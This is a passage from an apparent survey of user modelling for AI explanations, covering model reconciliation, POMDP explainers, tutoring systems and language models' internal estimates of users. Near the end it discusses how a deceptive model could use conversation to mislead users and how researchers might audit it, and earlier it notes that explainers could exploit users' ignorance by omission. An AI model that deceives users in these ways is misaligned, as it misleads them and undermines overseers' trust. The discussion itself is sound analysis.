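| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
| What the participant expected | 16 | 0 |

The averages come from different sets of rounds, so they give only a rough idea of the trade-off between travel and explanation. If one correction counts the same as less than 2 units of travel, the robot should take its best route and explain it. Between 2 and 7.5 units, the compromise is better, and above 7.5 the robot should do what the person expects. Even when the plan was already optimal on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The scoring encouraged this, because asking took away 5 points while a right answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one. Asking therefore made sense if the explanation raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.

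### When the system is unsure what the user believes

In practice, the system rarely knows the user's model exactly. Suppose the rescue building also has a flooded boiler room, and the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the commander believes it is dry and offers a 3-minute short cut. Mentioning only the west corridor would then work with a probability of 0.7. Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the explanation's *robustness*:

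$$R(E) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ is optimal in } M_i + E} P(M_i)$$

Each $M_i$ is one model that the user might have, and $P(M_i)$ is its probability. A *conformant explanation* has a robustness of 1, so it works for every candidate model. Here it would include both the west corridor and the flood.

The number of candidates doubles with each uncertain fact, but the system needs to check only two extremes. In the most permissive model, everything the user might think possible is possible, and in the most restrictive one, none of it is. If the robot's plan works in the restrictive model, it works in all the candidates. If no plan is quicker than it in the permissive model, none is quicker in any candidate. When the system corrects only the user's belief about the west corridor, the plan works in both models, but going through the boiler room is quicker in the permissive one. The system can fix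 this by also mentioning the flood.

Conformant explanations tend to include things the user already knows. In one of the book's examples, the robot is unsure about two paths, whether the commander knows that it can't use its hands, and whether she knows that clearing rubble takes hands, which gives 16 candidate models. The conformant explanation makes three corrections, and the commander already knew one of them. The rational rule would be less strict. In the boiler room case, mentioning the flood raises the chance of success by 0.30, so it is worth mentioning only if the penalty for the extra correction is less than 0.30.

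The robot could also ask whether the commander knows about the flood and explain only if she doesn't. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot can choose its questions to exploit what the user doesn't know, and that one could see this as lying by omission. The same calculation can find one explanation for a group if the system treats each member's model as a candidate.

### When there is no model of the user

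Sometimes the system has no list of candidate models either. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) describe a warehouse robot that occasionally interrupts its deliveries to visit a docking station, either to recharge or because it is carrying a fragile box that must go through a quality check there. These detours puzzle a new employee. Asking which step is puzzling may not help much, because someone who thinks the battery is full will still be confused after hearing that the station recharges it.

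Their method learns from other people instead. Observers read some of the messages the robot could give, such as how often it slips on certain parts of the floor, and then label individual steps the robot takes as understandable or not. From these labels, a program learns to predict whether a step will make sense to someone who has received a given set of messages. The explainer then searches for the set that takes the least effort to communicate and should make every step the user has watched understandable.

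The program is a listener model that predicts how messages affect people's reactions without explicitly representing their beliefs. The method assumes that the order of messages doesn't matter and that the observers understand the task much as the user does. An employee with an unusual misunderstanding would therefore get the explanation that suits a typical colleague.

Another substitute for a user model is a copy of the system's own. In *The Mirror Agent Model*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) represent the observer with the same network of variables as the robot but with different probabilities. The paper appeared online in 2026, but Persiani's own publication list, *Thesis Contents*, dates it to a 2022 workshop. When the robot has to describe its plan, it considers every combination of a given number of planned actions. It picks the combination that would make the observer most confident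 of the true plan and of the beliefs behind it:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o}\; \log P_U(\pi, b_S \mid o)$$

Here $o$ is what the robot mentions, $b_S$ is what the robot believes about the situation, and $P_U$ is the observer's probability.

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, tested this with people who tried to guess a robot's goal as it named its planned actions. They guessed the goal much sooner when the robot named the most informative actions first than when it named them in plan order or in reverse. The most informative actions were usually the ones that directly achieved part of the goal. A fixed rule of naming those actions first would need no observer model and might do nearly as well, but the study didn't test one.

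The later part of the Mirror Agent Model paper applies the idea to a simulated agent moving through tunnels of coloured cells. Each version of the agent earns rewards for walking on one colour. To explain itself, it highlights the cells that would best reveal which colour it seeks. The agent seeking red highlighted red cells and obstacles but not other colours, because those might have suggested a different goal. Persiani and Hellström looked at a few examples and didn't test the highlights on people. Like the simulated user built from ResNet-50, an observer model copied from the agent may be a poor guide to real people.

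### Measuring how much an explanation changes

People can also be more or less sure of each fact. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore give each statement in the user's model a weight. The user considers a possible state of the world more probable the more of these statements it satisfies, with heavier statements counting for more. An explanation has two parts, the statements $\epsilon^+$ that the user should accept and the statements $\epsilon^-$ that they should reject. Its *explanatory gain* for a fact $\varphi$ is

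$$G = \log_2 \frac{P(\varphi \mid \epsilon^+)}{P(\varphi)} + \log_2 \frac{P(\epsilon^+ \mid \neg\epsilon^-)}{P(\epsilon^+)}$$

The first term measures how much more probable the fact becomes once the user accepts $\epsilon^+$. The second measures how much easier $\epsilon^+$ is to accept once the user believes that $\epsilon^-$ is false.

The paper's example uses abstract letters, but it can be applied to a robot that has returned to its dock. The user believes, with a weight of 2 for each statement, that the robot charged this morning and that a robot that charged this morning can't have a low battery. They have no view on whether it would return to the dock, so they give that a probability of 0.5. The robot's reason is that its battery is low and that it docks whenever that happens. If the user accepted both statements, the probability of docking would rise from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 1 bit.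 But they give the two statements together a probability of only about 0.1, because a low battery conflicts with what they believe about charging. The explanation therefore also rejects the belief that charging this morning rules out a low battery. This raises the probability of the robot's reason to 0.5 and adds about 2.4 bits, for a total of about 3.4. The paper gives 3.47 because it rounds an intermediate figure.

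The second term may exaggerate what a person gains. In this logic, denying that charging this morning rules out a low battery implies that the robot did charge and its battery is low, so a user who rejects the rule learns half of the reason. A user who merely stopped believing the rule would give the robot's reason a probability of 0.25, and the total gain would be 2.4 bits.

Gain alone doesn't account for how believable an explanation is, so Vasileiou and colleagues add a bonus for statements that the user already considers probable and call the sum *explanatory power*. In their experiments, they measured how quickly a computer can find such explanations in benchmark problems. They assumed that the weights for the user's beliefs were available in advance and left learning them for later work.

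### The robot that left the cake outside

Spillner and colleagues propose a simpler record, which a household robot could build from ordinary contact with its owner. In their example of the cake on the patio, the robot doesn't know what the owner has missed or disagrees with. The owner may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge or that it is cold outside, or may think that a cake doesn't belong outdoors. Spillner and colleagues call the point of disagreement the *uncommon ground*.

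To find it, the robot gives each fact and rule in its reasoning up to three stars:

| Stars | Fact | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The owner told the robot | The owner explicitly supported it |
| 2 | The robot knows that the owner has observed it | The owner has used it |
| 1 | It is a common fact that the owner has agreed with before | The robot has used it without objection |
| 0 | No evidence that the owner shares it | No evidence that the owner shares it |

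The owner said that the cake was for later, so that fact has three stars. The owner has been in the kitchen and probably knows how warm it is there, so that fact has two. The robot has previously found another place for food that didn't fit in the fridge, and nobody objected, so that rule has one. Only the temperature on the patio has no stars, so the robot replies that it is cool outside today. This resolves the disagreement, because the owner had expected the cake to be in the hallway, which they thought was just as cool.

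This method requires much less than model reconciliation. The robot doesn't need a complete model of the owner, and it doesn't have to work out what they would have done with the cake. But it never checks whether its answer is enough. If the owner also thought the cake would fit in the fridge, hearing about the weather wouldn't explain why the robot hadn't put it there. Several facts may have no stars, and old stars may mislead if the owner has changed their mind. A rule can also get a star just because nobody complained, which is weak evidence that the owner agrees with it or even noticed it.

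This approach has the advantage of not assuming the robot is right. An owner who dislikes keeping food outdoors can learn which rule the robot followed and change it. Spillner and colleagues would let users edit rules of custom and preference but not the basic rules that keep the robot safe. Their proposal is conceptual, and they haven't tested the star system with users.

### A wheelchair robot that users can correct

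In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a wheelchair-mounted robot arm and its user correct each other. The arm is for people with severe motor impairments. The robot infers the user's mistaken belief from the question they ask. Someone who asks why the robot can't pick up the "greenish cup" presumably believes it can.

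A language model extracts the object and the action from the question and compares them with the robot's own records. It checks for four possible mismatches and one false alarm:

- The robot has no record of that kind of object.
- It knows the object but can't currently see one.
- It has never learned to do that action with that object.
- It can do the action, but something has to happen first, such as opening a door.
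- It can do the action now, so there is no real disagreement.

The robot explains the first mismatch it finds. If the user replies that the robot is wrong, for example because the microwave is already open, the robot changes its record. If it has failed to detect an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view, or add the object with the user's help. Users can correct the robot's view of the current scene this way, but they can't teach it new skills or new kinds of objects.

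In a pilot with the real robot, the experimenters asked the questions themselves, and the robot answered all of them correctly. They also wrote 40 test episodes for a simulated version and ran each one three times.

| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot can't see an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining what has to happen first | 11 | 79% |
| Suggesting how to find a missing object | 16 | 78% |

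Many of the errors in the second task came from the robot's internal names. One kitchen cabinet was named "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. A short dictionary of unusual names raised accuracy on this task to 92%, although Besch and colleagues wrote it after looking at the failures and tested it on the same 11 episodes. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three tasks.

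These figures measure whether the answers matched ones the researchers had written in advance. One of the researchers graded the answers, as did the language model that had produced them, though the two sets of grades agreed closely. The researchers haven't yet run a study with users, so they don't know whether people who depend on such a robot would find the explanations useful, or how often those people's questions would reveal what they had misunderstood.

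## Estimating the user's beliefs during a conversation

The wheelchair robot inferred its user's mistaken belief from a single question. In a longer conversation, the user reacts to much of what the explainer says, and the explainer can use each reaction to revise its user model.

### What a reaction reveals

A user's questions are often the best evidence of their beliefs because they can show exactly what the user has misunderstood. The explainer can also ask its own questions or observe the user's actions, such as a move in a game or a prediction of a robot's route. Nods and brief replies like "uh-huh", which linguists call *backchannels*, are harder to interpret. The linguist Jens Allwood and colleagues describe four levels of feedback: contact, perception, understanding and attitude. Evidence of a higher level is also evidence of the lower ones, so a user who asks a sensible question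 must have heard what came before. A nod may show only that the user heard. Silence is even more ambiguous because the user may have understood everything or stopped listening.

Suppose an explainer is teaching someone Quarto, a board game in which your opponent chooses the piece you place. The explainer thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the user knows this rule. The table gives made-up probabilities for three reactions.

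| Reaction | Chance if the user knows the rule | Chance if they don't | Probability afterwards that they know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Which piece should I pick for myself?" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Nods | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Stays silent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, as in the email filter example. For the confused question, the calculation gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 if the user knows the rule and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 if they don't. The probability that the user knows the rule therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.20.

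The explainer now states the rule. If the listener model predicts that 80% of people who don't know the rule will learn it from the statement, the probability that the user knows it rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.84. A nod would then raise it to 0.91, and silence to 0.87. Unlike the question, which was evidence about what the user already knew, the statement changed the estimate because the user probably learned from it.

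These updates are only as accurate as the chances in the table, which differ between people. Someone who nods at everything is equally likely to nod whether or not they know the rule, so their nods should not change the estimate.

### When to ask and when to tell

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a mathematical model for planning when the planner can't directly see the state it is trying to affect. For an explainer, the hidden state is what the user believes, the actions are messages, and the observations are the user's reactions. The explainer keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every reaction. A *policy* specifies which message to send for each set of probabilities, and the best policy has the highest expected reward over the whole conversation. It can include a question or a pause that teaches the user nothing, because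 the user's reaction can help the explainer choose later messages.

Asking isn't always worth the effort, though. The rescue robot in the previous section thought there was a 30% chance that its commander wrongly believed the boiler room was dry. Let $c$ be the effort of mentioning the flood and $q$ the effort of asking about it. If the robot asks first and mentions the flood only when necessary, the average effort is $q + 0.3c$. This is less than $c$ only if the question takes less than 70% of the effort of the statement. "Do you know the boiler room is flooded?" takes about as long as "The boiler room is flooded", so the robot should just say the latter. Questions are more useful when one answer settles whether the user needs several other messages.

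### Finding out a user's type by saying nothing

If users fall into types, each with its own set of mistaken beliefs, a user's answer to one question can show which of many messages that user needs. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, built an explainer that first finds the types and then works out which one the current user belongs to. It finds the types by collecting labels from observers, much as the warehouse robot's explainer did, and grouping observers who need similar messages.

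The main example is another rescue robot, with five types of supervisor. Type B wrongly thinks that picking up a first-aid kit and crossing a fence count against the robot, while type E thinks the same about refuelling and driving through a puddle. The supervisor watches the robot's plan one step at a time and labels every step so far as expected or unexpected.

In the POMDP, the supervisor's type is hidden. The explainer can add a message to the next batch, such as "the robot gains a reward for picking up the first-aid kit", or take an action called *explain*, which sends the batch and shows the next step. For a plan with $m$ steps, the total cost is

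$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\lambda\, C_e(E_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\big(1 - \ell_t(\tau_j, E_{1:i})\big)\, C_{\text{inexp}}\Big]$$

$C_e(E_i)$ is the penalty for the messages sent with step $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much messages count relative to confusion. $\ell_t$ is 1 if a supervisor of type $t$ would understand step $\tau_j$ given all the messages so far, and 0 otherwise. $C_{\text{inexp}}$ is the penalty for a step that makes no sense to the supervisor. The second sum covers all the steps shown so far, so a puzzling step adds the penalty again each time the robot takes another step without explaining it.

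To see why silence can help, suppose the supervisor is equally likely to be type B or type E. The robot picks up the kit, crosses a fence, refuels and drives through a puddle. Each message and each puzzling step carries a penalty of 1.

| Policy | Cost for type B | Cost for type E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send all four messages | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Explain the kit, then say nothing about the fence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
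| Say nothing about the kit | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

If the explainer sends the message about the kit, both types label that step as expected, so the explainer learns nothing about which type is watching. If it sends no message, type B labels the step as unexpected and type E doesn't. Type B is confused for one step, which adds a penalty of 1, and then needs two messages. Type E needs only the messages about refuelling and the puddle.

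Finding the exact best policy is impractical for long plans, so Soni and colleagues tested approximate methods on simulated users. One looks two steps ahead. Another, QMDP, assumes that it will learn the user's type right after its next action, so it never stays silent to find out the type. In the rescue task with $\lambda = 1$, an explainer that knew each user's type from the start had an average cost of 1.73. Both methods added 0.93 to that cost, while using a single listener model for everyone added 12.06. Planning to gather information made no difference here, probably because a wrong guess also reveals the type. If the explainer sends the message that suits type E and the user is still puzzled by the kit, type B becomes much more likely.

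They then tested QMDP with 40 people, each of whom learned the beliefs of one of the five types. Half received personalised explanations, and the other half received conformant ones, designed to make sense to every type.

| Average per person | Conformant | Personalised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 120 | 101 | 0.04 |
| Steps still puzzling at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.032 |
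| Quiz score out of 4 | 2.60 | 3.45 | 0.024 |

Personalised explanations did better on all three measures, although none of the differences would remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. Conformant explanations should have included every message people needed, so people given them may have done worse because they missed or forgot the relevant messages among the rest. The experiment also suited the method unusually well, because the researchers had given participants exactly the beliefs that the explainer checked for, whereas real supervisors may fit none of the five types.

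### Teaching a board game with SNAPE-PM

A user's attention and effort can also change during a conversation. *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) describes a system that teaches the game Quarto and tracks some of these changes. The system divides the game into blocks of related facts and plans its explanation one block at a time. *SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) gives the system a more detailed user model, called a *partner model*.

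Part of this model is a list of facts about the game, each with an estimate of how well the user understands it. The other part estimates four features of the user:

- *Expertise* is familiarity with board games in general. Positive feedback raises the estimate, because an earlier study found that people who considered themselves experts gave more of it.
- *Cognitive load* is how much of the user's working memory is in use. The system infers it from expertise and from whether the user is typing more slowly and deleting more than usual.
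- *Attentiveness* is how likely the user is to take in what the system says. Frequent feedback of any kind suggests that it is high.
- *Cooperativeness* is how willing the user is to take an active part, which the system judges from typed questions.

A dynamic Bayesian network, which links each estimate to the previous one and to the latest evidence, gives every feature a probability of being low, medium or high. Each turn then has four stages:

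1. The user clicks a positive or negative smiley, types a question or does nothing.
2. The system updates its estimate of how well they understand the latest fact, along with the four features.
3. It builds a new decision problem, in which the likely effect of each possible message depends on the updated estimates.
4. It simulates many possible continuations, using a method called Monte Carlo tree search, and chooses the next message.

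For example, suppose the system tells a user that in Quarto the opponent picks the piece the user plays, and the user clicks the negative smiley. The system can rephrase the rule, add a detail, give an example or compare Quarto with another game. If $A$ is the user's estimated attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the message gets through is $(1 + A)/2$ for rephrasing or adding a detail, but only $A$ for an example or a comparison. With $A = 0.4$, these chances are 0.7 and 0.4, so the simpler messages are more likely to get through to a distracted user.

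A successful message of any of the four types closes half of the remaining gap in understanding, then adds a bonus that depends on the user's expertise $E$. For a fact of the lowest complexity, the bonus is $0.5E$ for rephrasing or an example and $E^2$ for a detail or a comparison. These bonuses are 0.15 and 0.09 for a novice with $E = 0.3$, and 0.40 and 0.64 for an expert with $E = 0.8$, so a comparison with noughts and crosses is more attractive when the user is an expert.

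The system says less at once when the user's estimated cognitive load, $L$, is higher. It limits the total complexity of what it says to $5(1 - L)$. At $L = 0.6$, the limit is 2, which allows two simple, related facts or one harder fact.

The decision process is *non-stationary*, meaning that a message's effects change as the system's estimates of the user change. It isn't a POMDP, because the system treats its current estimates as correct when it plans, so it never chooses a message in order to learn about the user from their reaction. Robrecht and colleagues had also not yet included questions that check the user's understanding among its planning options.

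### Tests with simulated and real players

The 2025 tests used only simulated users. Four had fixed habits, and the system explained the game to each of them 140 times.

| Simulated user | Chance of no reaction | Chance that a reaction is positive | Average estimate of expertise | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 0.79 | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 0.61 | 173 |
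| Harry | 40% | 30% | 0.47 | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 0.47 | 482 |

The system mostly introduced new facts to Hermione and Ron, and mostly reviewed old ones with Harry and Neville. A fifth user, Luna, changed her habits every 30 turns. When she became slow but stayed attentive, the estimate of her expertise dropped quickly. When she became clever again while inattentive, the estimate rose slowly because she gave the system little evidence.

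These tests show that the system adapts but can't show that adapting helps. The simulated users reacted with fixed probabilities whatever the system told them, so no choice of message could have improved their understanding. They also reacted far more often than real users do. Robrecht and colleagues report that the frequency of substantive feedback, such as questions, was 0 to 0.6 when people explained things to each other, but only 0 to 0.1 when the explainer was a computer.

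The journal version, *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), adds an experiment with 199 people. One group saw each fact once and couldn't react. A second group used a version that tracked their knowledge but kept the four features fixed, and a third used the full system. Everyone then took a test on Quarto that included choosing moves in game situations.

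The full system led to significantly better scores than the fixed explanation for both general understanding (p = 0.028) and deep understanding (p = 0.036). The knowledge-only version scored between the other two and didn't differ significantly from either. The article takes this as evidence that the four features help, but showing that would require a significant difference between the two adaptive versions. The features didn't make explanations shorter either. Both adaptive versions took about 147 turns on average, compared with 80 for the fixed explanation, so the full system's benefit might come from extra repetition and the chance to ask questions, with little from the partner model.

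However, users found the fixed explanation more consistent than either adaptive one, and better structured than the full system's. Sometimes the full system correctly identified a question but explained something else first, because it estimated that the user wasn't ready for the answer. That may be sensible planning, but a user who has just asked a question will probably think the system has ignored it.

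### Choosing the instructions for a language model

A POMDP can also choose how a language model should phrase an explanation. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that explains plans for teams of robots and people, for example on a building site. The hidden state is the user's attention and understanding. The actions fill three blanks in the prompt, with 12 possible combinations: how much detail to give, whether to be formal or casual, and whether to write a paragraph, a step-by-step list or bullet points.

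COMPASS scores each option by how often users with the same profile, such as AI experts, have accepted explanations that used it. With $n_a$ acceptances and $n_r$ rejections, the estimated acceptance rate and the utility are

$$r = \frac{n_a + 1}{n_a + n_r + 2}, \qquad U = 5 + 15\,\kappa\, r^{0.88}$$

The value of $\kappa$ is 1 if the option suits the user's hidden state, 0.75 if it partly does and 0.5 if it doesn't. In one demonstration, AI experts had accepted paragraphs 29 times and rejected them 8 times, which gives a utility of 16.9 for a well-matched user. After more feedback brought the totals to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections, the utility fell to 11.3, and COMPASS switched to lists. When it then estimated that the user was tired, it chose a shorter explanation with bullet points.

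COMPASS uses a POMDP much more simply than Soni and colleagues' explainer does. In the paper's model, filling a gap neither changes the user's state nor produces a new reaction, so COMPASS has no reason to stay silent or ask a question. A separate predictor, which Vázquez and colleagues assume is available, has to estimate the user's attention and understanding.

Their survey of 32 people didn't test how well the POMDP adapts. Participants rated an initial explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they would prefer, and then rated a new one written to those preferences. For the building-site plan, 40 of the 96 ratings went up, 30 went down and 26 stayed the same. The survey had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much the changes affected the ratings. But if people often don't prefer an explanation written to their own specifications, they are even less likely to prefer one written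 to a system's guess at those specifications. Participants also didn't always recognise the intended settings. Of the 19 people whose first explanation was supposed to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

### Conditions under which the conversation succeeds

None of these systems guarantees that the user will eventually understand. In *Tailoring Explanations Through Conversation*, Luo, Studer and Dastani prove such a guarantee for their framework, which uses justification logic to represent both people's beliefs and their reasons for them. An explanation is a chain or tree of statements, and the user understands it if they can justify all of its starting points and each step from one statement to the next.

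In their example, a chatbot tells a sick user to drink more water because being sick causes fluid loss, which water replaces. The user reports that they accept being sick but don't see why it would cause fluid loss, so they can't follow the conclusion either. The chatbot can infer that the step from sickness to fluid loss failed, but not whether the user would follow the step from fluid loss to drinking water, because the user never got that far.

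The system then rules out every explanation containing a part that the user is known to be unable to justify. From the rest, it chooses the one with the fewest parts that the user may or may not be able to justify, breaking ties by the fewest steps. Explaining how sickness causes fluid loss would take many steps, so the system instead explains that being sick makes you thirsty and that you should drink when you are thirsty. The user can follow both steps, and the conversation ends.

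Luo and colleagues prove that a conversation following these rules can always end in understanding if four conditions hold:

- at least one explanation exists that the user can understand
- the explainer knows that explanation
- the user's feedback is truthful
- the number of possible explanations is finite

The idea behind the proof is that truthful feedback never rules out a part that the user can justify, so the good explanation always remains available. The explainer eventually runs out of other explanations and has to try the good one.

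The theorem's only limit on how long this takes is the number of explanations, and a real user may give up first. Its condition on feedback is also hard to meet, because people often say they understand something when they don't, and the framework treats even a wrong answer as certain. If the user mistakenly says they can't follow a step, the explainer never uses it again, even if the only good explanation depends on it. A Bayesian explainer would treat the step as less promising but could return to it later. Luo and colleagues don't test the method on people.

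### How human explainers revise their view of a partner

Human explainers may not track their listener's knowledge very closely, so they may not be a good model for an AI system to copy. In *Changes in Partner Models*, Buhl, Fisher and Rohlfing (2024) studied 59 pairs of people in which one person explained the game Quarto to the other without the game present. The explanations lasted five and a half minutes on average. Before and after explaining, the explainers rated their partner on seven scales from 1 to 7.

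| Explainer's view of the partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Is a real game expert | 3.38 | 4.34 |
| Finds the explanation very interesting | 4.86 | 5.27 |
| Can contribute well to explanations | 5.46 | 6.14 |
| Is cooperative | 5.92 | 6.39 |

All four increases were statistically significant. Ratings of the partner's mood rose slightly, while ratings of how much they liked games and wanted to win barely changed.

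Buhl and colleagues then compared the final ratings with what the partners had said. Partners who asked more factual questions, or who summarised or paraphrased more, tended to get higher ratings for contributing well. But the rating for expertise did not correlate significantly with any of the 13 kinds of remark they counted, including questions. The other links are also uncertain, because the researchers calculated 91 correlations and six were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce four or five.

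The study may underestimate what explainers notice. Its only question about knowledge was whether the partner was "a real game expert". An explainer could deny this and still know exactly which rule of Quarto the partner had misunderstood. The study also didn't check the explainers' ratings against what their partners actually knew.

Earlier research on tutoring suggests that it is difficult to estimate what another person believes. Buhl and colleagues cite work in which inexperienced tutors overestimated what their students knew and overlooked the students' false beliefs. They also cite a study in which tutors were told what each student already knew. These tutors adapted their explanations, and their students misunderstood less and learned more.

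## Language models that adapt their explanations to the reader

A language model can write a different explanation for every reader without a list of user types or a decision process. A reader who says they are new to a subject will usually get shorter words and more background. It is harder to find out what the model has assumed about that reader, and whether the explanation contains what they need or only sounds simpler.

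### Where the user model is

The simplest user model a language model can have is the conversation. If a user has said that they know nothing about gravitational waves, the language model processes that remark again for every reply. This user model is implicit, because nothing in the system lists what the user knows. An explicit user model is a written record of what the user knows, which the system keeps and updates. COMPASS, described in the previous section, kept such a record outside the language model.

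Users can correct a written record more easily. In *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, which suggests contacts to students on an online master's course. If a student writes that they work in Atlanta but were born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as their current location. When the student objects, SAMI finds the step that misread the post, changes the entry and tells the student what went wrong. Some commercial assistants also keep records. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User awareness in frontier models* that the coding assistant Claude Code has memory files for facts about its user and gives the model the user's email address.

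Language models also form estimates about the user that nobody has written down. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. A model that answers with the rate for the euro has apparently inferred that the user is French. The paper calls this a *revealed belief*, meaning an assumption about the user that the model's later answers depend on. A revealed belief may be wrong, but it is the part of the user model that affects what the user reads.

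### Reading and changing the internal estimate

Choi and colleagues trained a second language model to read the first model's internal activity and answer questions about the user. On a set of real conversations, its answers about the user's gender matched the first model's revealed belief 73% of the time and the actual gender 61% of the time. When asked directly, the first model gave the actual gender 56% of the time.

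An estimate that researchers can read may still have no effect on the model's replies. To test this, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for a representation of the user that they could also rewrite. They used two copies of the same model. The first copy reads a conversation, and the second sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their level of education. A matrix $A$ compresses the first copy's internal activity $h_1$ into 128 numbers, and a matrix $B$ adds them to the activity of the second copy:

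$$v = A\,h_1, \qquad h_2' = h_2 + B\,v$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, until the second copy answers as the model would after reading the conversation. The second copy isn't given the conversation, so it can get information about this particular user only from the 128 numbers in $v$.

Holmov and colleagues then changed $v$ to describe a different user, for example a woman instead of a man. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answers about that attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% when they edited the full internal activity and 13% for a random edit. In two other models, editing $v$ beat editing the full activity by only 23 and 13 percentage points. Editing $v$ in Llama also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so a user who corrected one estimate might alter several more.

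An early prototype dashboard showed users a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them make such corrections themselves. But what a model appears to assume about a user depends on how it is asked. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. When Holmov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, a Llama-3.1 model's default user was male, European and middle-income, though the model had little confidence in any of these answers. A dashboard that displayed either result as the model's view of the user would mislead people.

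How the user reveals an attribute matters too. Holmov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on conversations that open with an explicit cue about the user. They scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones. Classifiers trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on the natural ones. The comparison is a little unfair, because the correct answer was the stated attribute for conversations with a cue and the model's own guess for natural ones. Even so, an experiment in which users say they are beginners may be weak evidence of what a model infers when they don't.

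A rational explainer needs information more specific than any of the 13 user attributes that Holmov and colleagues list. To explain a refused loan, for example, it has to estimate whether the applicant knows that the time they have lived at their address counts. Attributes such as education and complexity of reasoning are at best weak evidence of that. Holmov and colleagues' experiments show that language models have internal user models that affect their output, including which requests they refuse, but not that these user models contain the beliefs an explanation should change.

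A model's internal estimates of the reader also make it harder to give everyone the same explanation. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations with and without demographic hints in five models. They found an internal signal that tracked how far the recommendations shifted, with correlations of up to 0.87. Removing this signal often suppressed the shift better than telling the model to ignore demographics, so a developer who wants reflexive explanations can't rely on asking the model to disregard the reader. The removal sometimes affected other attributes too, depending on the model and the attribute.

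### Agentic interpretability

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed making the user model central to how people come to understand AI. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* sets three conditions for a method of this kind:

- The model helps proactively, for instance by clearing up a confusion that the user hasn't asked about.
- The explanation takes several turns, so both sides can ask questions and correct misunderstandings.
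- The model builds a mental model of the user, and uses it to help the user build a better mental model of the AI.

The paper describes a hypothetical language model that could teach the ideas in AlphaZero's play. The model would infer, for example, that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quieter positions. It would then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone, instead of showing everyone the same set of positions.

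The paper argues that a user model is necessary by describing a language model that tries hard to explain but has no information about the user. It might succeed with simple ideas by putting great effort into one answer. For anything complex, it would have to guess what the user needs or cover every possibility, so it would depend on "luck or verbosity". The user would also have to keep repeating, for example, that they don't know string theory and want only enough for casual conversation.

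This is a good argument against ignoring the user altogether, but not against writing one explanation that addresses what most readers misunderstand. In the study of Alice and Bob, a fixed assumption about the listener matched people's choices almost as well as individual estimates did. The argument is strongest when readers differ greatly and the subject takes many steps to explain.

The paper contrasts this approach with *inspective* interpretability, which examines the network directly through feature attributions, influential training examples or maps of its internal mechanisms. Several people can examine and dispute the same attribution, example or map, whereas a conversation differs with each user. The paper suggests asking the model for a summary at the end of the conversation. Others could check this summary against what the model said, but not against what happened inside it.

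A more serious objection is that the method needs the model's cooperation, and a deceptive model could use the conversation to mislead the user. The paper largely accepts this and recommends inspective methods for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. It also argues that 2025 was a good time to learn from advanced models because most of them did not consistently show severe, overt deception.

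It does suggest that researchers could use conversation even with a model that may be deceptive, by questioning it while altering its internal activity, much as surgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence it doesn't control, and a long conversation would give it many chances to make a mistake.

The paper reports no test of this idea, and there are two reasons to doubt it. A good user model would also help a deceptive explainer predict what the user is unlikely to check. And contradictions would be hard to interpret, since an honest model that misunderstands its own workings would produce them too.

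### A teacher that simulates its student

*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) tested whether a language model can use a user model to decide when to explain. One language model acted as the teacher and a smaller one as the student, which answered questions that take several steps of reasoning. The teacher could explain only a fixed share of the questions, and the student answered the rest using its own reasoning.

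The teacher first saw a few examples of the student's answers with and without help. For each new question, it then predicted how much confidence the student would have in the right answer after its own reasoning, $\hat{c}_{\text{pre}}$, and after the teacher's explanation, $\hat{c}_{\text{post}}$. The expected utility of explaining is the difference:

$$\hat{U} = \hat{c}_{\text{post}} - \hat{c}_{\text{pre}}$$

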